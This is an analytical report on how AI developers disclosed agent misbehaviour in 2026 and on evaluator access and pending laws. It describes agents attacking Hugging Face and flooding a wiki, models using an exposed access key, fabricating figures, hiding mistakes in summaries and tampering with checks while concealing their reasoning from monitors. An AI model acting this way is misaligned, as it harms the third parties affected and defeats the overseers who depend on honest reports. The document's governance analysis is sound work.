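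OpenAI might argue that it needed the 30 days to establish what had happened, but its conduct in July weakens that argument. It told Hugging Face on the day it suspected its agents, informed the public a day later and then spent five weeks filling in the details. OpenAI may have disclosed this attack sooner because it was more serious, or because Hugging Face had already announced it and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, whose role would have come out anyway. In the Australian case, nobody outside the company knew about the incident. Jung and Kwon's model of disclosure, in which outside news prompts a firm to reveal what it has withheld, predicts this pattern, but two cases are too few to tell the explanations apart.

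### Incidents that OpenAI knew about and did not disclose

The wiki incident was more clearly a reporting problem. At some point in 2026, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

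Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Outsiders discovered the incident because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. Researchers would have no such record of a break-in on a private server.

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, rather than as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* contrasts this with the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI followed its usual procedure for security incidents. The choice seems to have mattered a great deal, because security teams have long made a habit of telling victims quickly, while misalignment researchers are used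 to collecting examples and publishing them later. OpenAI also said, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. That was true, but a company can tell a website's owner what its software has done there without an industry standard.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. In one, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission while looking for a California county's earnings figures, then invented the figures when it could not find them. In another, a model rewrote summaries of its own work to hide mistakes. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company admitted its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent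 than ideal", because it had often waited to publish several cases together.

OpenAI discovered the oldest cases on 25 May and the newest on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, so it waited 114 and 38 days respectively to disclose them. One of the older cases also seems to have gone undetected for about seven months. The Indian Express reports that in October 2025 a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. This appears to be a case OpenAI discovered on 25 May, in which a model did this to answer a question about lakes.

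Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. If the count starts at discovery, a case found on 25 May would have become public by 10 June under the 12-day target, instead of on 16 September. But complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, have no time limit. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these. OpenAI had known about the breach for 36 days by 16 September, but did not include it in the six cases it published that day.

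In at least one other set of incidents, outsiders made the discovery. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests. The company depended on the testers to report what they saw, so developers may also have to wait for others to tell them what their models have done.

### Whether existing deadlines would have helped

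A reporting deadline could have shortened the Medicare delay only after OpenAI learned of the break-in. If OpenAI had reported within New York's 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 14 August, 57 days after the break-in. Under the European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, it would have heard within 59 days, and under California's 15-day deadline, within 69. Even the strictest deadline would not have shortened about two thirds of the 84-day delay, because OpenAI did not yet know about the break-in.

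The remaining third still matters. If Services Australia had received the email on 14 August and handled it at the same speed, it would have closed the portal around 19 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did.

None of these rules would have helped Australia. New York's deadline is not yet in force, and the break-in probably falls outside California's narrow definition of an incident. More fundamentally, companies send these reports to officials in Albany, Sacramento or Brussels, who may have no duty to alert a health agency in Canberra. Companies would need a separate deadline for telling the victim. Governments would also have to provide an address for urgent warnings, so that they don't wait in an inbox meant for public enquiries.

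The Next Web notes that the European code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident, which involved thousands of unwanted posts on a forgotten website, does not clearly count as either. The six smaller cases would be even harder to fit into those categories. A simple quarterly list of such oddities would take little work and would let officials see whether a kind of behaviour was spreading. In both the wiki incident and the attack on Hugging Face, large numbers of agents had begun acting together without permission, a pattern that neither incident would have revealed alone.

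A rule on reporting near misses might have applied before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July compromise within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July. A report by either date probably would not have prevented anything. OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what the agents were doing, so the report would probably have described a software flaw and an outage, and the regulator would have had very little time to ask the right question. A report of the late-May observations would have given the regulator six weeks, but only if the team that made them had recognised their importance.

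### The Australian review

Australian law at the time did not require OpenAI to tell the government. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing in October that notifying the authorities was at their own discretion, and that both said they would welcome a law requiring it. They could say this without committing to anything, but a company that feared being the only one to disclose would probably say the same.

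The government had commissioned a Rapid Review of the incident in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the findings, so the emails released two weeks later gave the public a fuller chronology than the review did.

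The third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", explicitly including misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. This would cover the wiki, which falls between the European categories. The recommendation does not specify how long companies would have to report. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the definition of an incident and the meaning of "rapidly" among the open questions. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator to enforce it.

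Two other recommendations could have opposite effects on companies' willingness to report incidents. The eighth asks officials to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This would make companies more careful, but also make honest reports riskier to write. The fourth asks officials to explore protections for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. These would be modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it. If the offence becomes law without the protections, companies' lawyers will have a strong argument for disclosing as little as possible.

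A duty to report only what a company knows could also discourage it from looking for breaches, since each discovery might bring a deadline, bad publicity and perhaps a prosecution. Matthews and Postlewaite's sellers avoid tests for a similar reason, because they would have to publish the results. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records. Australia's proposals partly address this problem, since companies would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and identify serious risks. To catch a similar breach, the law would probably also have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and search them regularly. A duty to report would not have applied for 54 of the 84 days in the Medicare case, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach.

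## Outside evaluators and whistleblowers inside the companies, 2024 to 2026

Some of OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May 2026, weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. An outsider could have learned of those signs only by hearing from an employee willing to talk or by working inside the company. Employees of AI companies have campaigned since 2024 for the right to share such information, and in 2026 a few outside evaluators began working in the companies' offices.

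### Employees who want to warn outsiders

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the transparency proposal in TIME. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

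The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff criticise openly, and to give them an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Its most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could hardly accept this without limits, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

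The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports Altman's statement that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options already granted.

California's SB 53 turned part of the letter into law. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence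 that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

These protections leave out ordinary engineers, who may be the first to notice that an agent has reached the internet. California's general whistleblower law still covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 also does not protect reports made to journalists or to independent evaluators such as METR.

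### The dismissals at OpenAI

The omission of evaluators soon mattered. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on making models act as people intend. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI accused them of passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports at the time identified neither the organisation nor the material.

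The researchers gave their account on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believed he was actually fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

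OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports this statement and the researchers' claim that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The accounts may overlap, if OpenAI believed the researchers had gone beyond what it had authorised and the researchers believed their jobs allowed it. All three had posted about AI risk in the weeks before. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI could cite this post as proof that it tolerated criticism, while his supporters could point out that he was no longer at OpenAI three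 weeks later. OpenAI could have narrowed the dispute by publishing the rule it thought the researchers had broken, without revealing the information itself.

A similar dispute had followed OpenAI's dismissal of another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024. Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired* reports his claim that he sent board members a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had checked for sensitive details before sharing, and that such sharing was normal at the company. OpenAI said it disagreed with many of the claims he later made about its work. Outsiders could not judge this case either, because they would have had to read the document to know whether it was sensitive.

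SB 53 might give the three researchers a partial case. They probably count as protected employees, and Korbak warned people inside the company. But he would have to show that his warnings described a specific and substantial danger, and a general loss of insight into agents' reasoning may not be specific enough. The act would not protect his conversations with METR.

Whatever happened, employees who read about the case will probably be more careful about what they tell METR. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. A contract that gives evaluators access to records and staff can reduce this risk for employees, because it settles in advance what they may share.

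### What evaluators hope to find inside

METR had no such contracts in 2024. It had tried informal testing with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, who gave it some non-public access and computing credits. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access but did not yet have them. As late as November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described outside assessment mainly as a way to test frontier models and check claims about their abilities and safeguards.

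Testing a finished model shows how it behaves, but often not why. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passes a set of checks, and the model learns to tamper with the checks. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches some of the tampering, and the developer penalises every case it catches. The model might become honest, or it might learn to tamper without writing about it. OpenAI researchers saw the second outcome in an experiment they published in 2025. An outsider testing the final model would find very little suspicious reasoning in either case. An evaluator who could read the training records would know that the developer had penalised such reasoning, so its absence would be weaker evidence that the model is honest.

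Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will examine four claims, according to the OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An outsider with good access to a finished model could begin to check the second and fourth claims. Checking the first and third requires training data, notes on how staff intervened during training, and logs of what agents did during internal use.

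Some important information is not in any orderly record. In the Hugging Face case, different employees knew about different warnings and nobody with authority connected them, though an evaluator who talked to several teams might have. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

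Support for deep access was growing before the summer's incidents. AVERI, an auditing institute that opened in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published a framework with 47 co-authors. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. In March, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

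### The September pledges and three arrangements

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic to check whether the company kept its safety commitments and how well its models were aligned. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

By then OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which is described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses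 what happens inside models).

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Access | Publication | Redaction rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | One from each | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff; escorted, on OpenAI's devices | 61-page report for OpenAI; broad summary for the public | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the cuts |
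| METR at Anthropic | Six | No end date reported | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Without Anthropic's approval | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute cuts in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect of cuts |
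| METR at OpenAI | No number reported | No dates reported | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from one large training run | After OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No number reported | No dates reported | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | After OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No number reported | No dates reported | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public | Confidential information |

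The pilot uncovered several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The findings were also slow to reach the public, with the summary coming out 72 days after the work ended. METR and Redwood said they had not meant the exercise to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

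Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge. The highest tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If no review appears, readers will not know whether SecureBio was slow or Anthropic refused permission.

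Anthropic did not offer METR these terms from the start. Reuters reported in the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal, in which it asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

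### How far the November terms fall short

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR 33 days after the pledges, and for METR, the arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the evaluators have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

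OpenAI took 65 days, and its terms are hard to describe as "employee-like". An employee can usually write to any colleague, but OpenAI must approve Apollo's interviewees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx points out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

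Interviews limited to a list of approved staff could miss the people who know about a problem. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run, five of them know about a problem, and OpenAI approves 20 for interviews. If OpenAI chose the 20 at random, there would be about a 41 per cent chance that the list included at least one of the five. OpenAI will presumably choose people for what they know, which could raise that chance, but it also has a reason to leave out the employees most likely to embarrass it.

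Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is also narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

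In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that this is only the first phase. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said they would see some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September, according to IT Pro, but those commitments are weaker than Altman's pledge.

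Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he thinks that the work is valuable, that the partners are credible, and that OpenAI deserves some credit for doing the work voluntarily.

That judgment seems fair. Access to checkpoints and training records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is much more than outsiders had a year earlier, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI has also gone further than Anthropic in one respect, by giving several organisations specific questions about training at the same time. But evaluators who can study only what the company selects are likely to find problems where the company already expected them.

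### What the evaluators may publish

Companies' redaction rights determine what readers learn. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May, the companies approved the non-public facts that could appear. During OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators could not disclose what the company had cut. Of the three arrangements, METR's contract with Anthropic is the best for readers, because METR can say that it disagrees with a cut without revealing what was removed.

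This right also helps outsiders, who can see from a visible redaction that something was withheld. In Dye's model, they cannot tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. If METR adds that the missing passage weakens the case for the AI model's safety, readers also learn roughly which way the evidence points.

Apollo also cannot publish anything based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer might mention, for example, that someone switched off a monitor for two weeks in September. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If it finds no logs, it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but presumably not what the engineer said.

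A sensible reason for such a rule is that employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. But when an event left no record, the rule also makes the outcome depend on what OpenAI is willing to confirm. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore probably its contract's most important protection for readers.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture may also matter more than it seems. A developer could build a model that does less of its reasoning in visible text and more in internal numbers, which nobody can read directly. Such a design would be both a valuable trade secret and a serious safety concern, and it is close to what Korbak says worried him at OpenAI. METR might notice that the written reasoning had become shorter, but without access to the design it would have to guess why. A person familiar with evaluators' past dealings with the companies told Reuters that such information,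 which is both commercially crucial and relevant to risk, had led to disputes and redactions.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has long kept teams of resident examiners at such banks. They read internal documents, meet managers and follow a bank's risks all year, instead of judging it by its annual accounts. The comparison fits METR's researchers as far as daily access goes.

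METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a national bank cannot by law choose its examiners or send them away. Bank examiners can look into all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, while theirs are mostly confidential by law.

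Even examiners with legal powers can fail to follow up on warnings they receive. In 2016 Wells Fargo paid fines because its staff had opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. An internal OCC review the following year found that its examiners had known since 2010 of more than 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the bank's sales incentives. The examiners had raised the complaints with a senior executive but had not properly followed them up. Their access and the employees' complaints were not enough without someone who treated the complaints as a pattern.

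### Too few people for too many records

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, he says, and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

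The Hugging Face investigation supports him. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. At eight hours a day, they had 144 working hours between them, enough to read about 1,700 records at five minutes each. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they wrote in their report had significantly worse judgment and reliability than people. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

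Six full-time researchers at Anthropic work about 240 hours a week, so they exceed that total within four days. They also get to know the company and learn which records are worth reading. Evaluators who can choose what to look at do not need to read everything, just as an accountant checks a sample of invoices without telling the client which ones. A small team with free choice may therefore learn more than a large one restricted to an approved list. It will still miss things, and its reports would be more useful if they stated what share of the relevant records a person had read.

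### Guests of the company

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR has largely dealt with the financial part of this problem by refusing payment for its risk assessments. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing access to one company would not threaten its finances. But research organisations also value the access itself, which donors cannot provide.

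Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it deserves less weight as an outside check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of independence.

The host company can also penalize employees who help evaluators, as the October dismissals suggested to many people at the time. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced two new assessments with METR, so the fear was at least partly wrong. Longer contracts would reduce evaluators' dependence on the host company, especially if it had to explain publicly why it ended one early.

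### Secrets that evaluators could carry to rivals

The companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its researchers could reveal a secret without leaking a document. If a researcher saw an unusual training method at one company and then asked the other for records of the same method, the request would hint that the first company uses it.

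Theft is also a risk. METR candidly disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The incident showed that an evaluator with access to several companies is an attractive target.

Several measures can partly protect confidential information. In the OpenAI pilot, the researchers used devices that never left the building. An evaluator could assign separate teams to rival companies and keep their notes apart. For some tests, technical methods can also protect both sides' secrets. MINT Research describes one arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's questions. These technical methods suit a fixed set of test questions but are of little help to someone who needs to read engineers' notes.

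The companies also already accept much of this risk from their own staff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had previously worked at OpenAI, and researchers often move between the leading companies. Six evaluators under strict confidentiality rules add little to the risk from hundreds of employees who know more and may one day work for a competitor. The fear of leaks justifies locked laptops and separate teams, but it is a weak reason to stop evaluators from saying that a company has cut something from their report.

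### Learning without power

None of the reported terms lets an evaluator halt a training run, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. If METR's staff at Anthropic discovered that a run in progress was rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes, they could tell the people in charge, but Anthropic would decide whether to continue.

If it did continue, METR could publish its finding. If METR noticed the problem on day 30 of a 100-day run and took as long to publish as it and Redwood did after their pilot, readers would learn about the problem on day 102.

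## Who can act on the information: powers and proposals in late 2026

Outside evaluators can only warn. In December 2026, the developer nearly always decides whether to stop a training run. Of the outside bodies in the table with existing powers, only the European Commission can order a model off the market under a law written for AI. The last six rows are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Who may delay, restrict or stop a model | Stage | Start |
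|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission | Release and after | Powers since 2 August 2026 |
| State disclosure laws | State officials and the public | Only the developer | Mostly release and after | California now; New York from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Only the developer, under the order itself | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Since August 2026 |
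| White House accord | The company's board and outside auditor | Only the developer | Internal controls at any stage | Dates from 31 December 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators' contracts | Evaluators; the public after redactions | Only the developer | Training to release | Since October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary | Before internal use and before release | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
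| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | The government, by refusing approval | Before release | No date reported |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use and release, in the July version | No date reported |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators; Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Release or use | No date reported |
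| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | The same department | After an incident | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
| Australian AI Standards | A new regulator | No halting power announced | All stages | Legislation planned for 2027 |

### What the European Commission can do

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under EU law since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give the evaluators access through its usual interface or by other technical means, which can include the source code.

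When an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading answers.

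The best-known use of these powers so far is the round of more than 30 requests for information that the Commission confirmed in late August. Requests are the mildest step available, so they are little evidence of whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model.

It would also usually have to decide late, because the detailed report on a model normally arrives around the launch. A company that withdrew its model from Europe could still use it in California.

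### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and at first had few dates. CNA (2026) reported that members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes the developer xAI) on 3 December and agreed on some dates.

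By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, and a board committee could meet to review compliance on the day the standards are finished. The early start may still be useful if the auditors help to write the standards. CNA lists no date for a report to the government, so officials may learn only that an auditor exists, and the company decides how to respond if the auditor finds something alarming.

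### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could still adopt the power to order an emergency shutdown, which was among the state's November recommendations (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

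The bills differ in when the government would find out about a danger. In the earlier example, a company learns on 1 March 2027 that a checkpoint can turn descriptions of software flaws into working attacks. Suppose its staff start using the model on 1 April and the company plans to release it on 1 July.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Under the bill, government evaluators working inside the company would test the model before 1 April. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

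The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a model's release. Independent organisations would do the testing. In the example, the government would have to decide before 1 July, but the developer's staff could already have used the model for three months.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but, unlike the SAFE AI Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan revised it in November without Obernolte's formal support. The July version contained an unusually broad power that would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Secretary could have issued a provisional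 order sooner, on a preliminary determination. In the example, the Secretary could have acted in March, but only if someone had reported the test result.

The revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act goes further on this point. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models grow in capability, or how much goes into developing them, and require a given level of human oversight. They believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need a measure of progress that companies could not easily game. That will probably be hard to find, judging by the dispute over what it means for Claude to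 "lead" a project.

The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Victims such as Hugging Face could then act on what they know without waiting for a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties consequences, but finds that the June federal blueprint it examined leaves the liability standard undecided.

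The bill's main weakness is its timetable. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect until September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but might have no evaluators inside companies to identify which one to halt.

### Anthropic's draft and the kill switch

Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a process in which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours. Only the department could try to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

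The judge could agree only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the 72 hours would start when the assessment ends. An evaluator who found the danger in the first week of an eight-week assessment could therefore wait more than seven weeks before telling anyone in government. A deadline that started at the finding would prevent this delay.

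In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. He has a point, because the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models in 2026 without first persuading a judge of anything like this. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

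On 30 November Dario Amodei published a much stronger outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, a government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor. It is unclear which of the two documents Anthropic will lobby for where they conflict.

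The narrower AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

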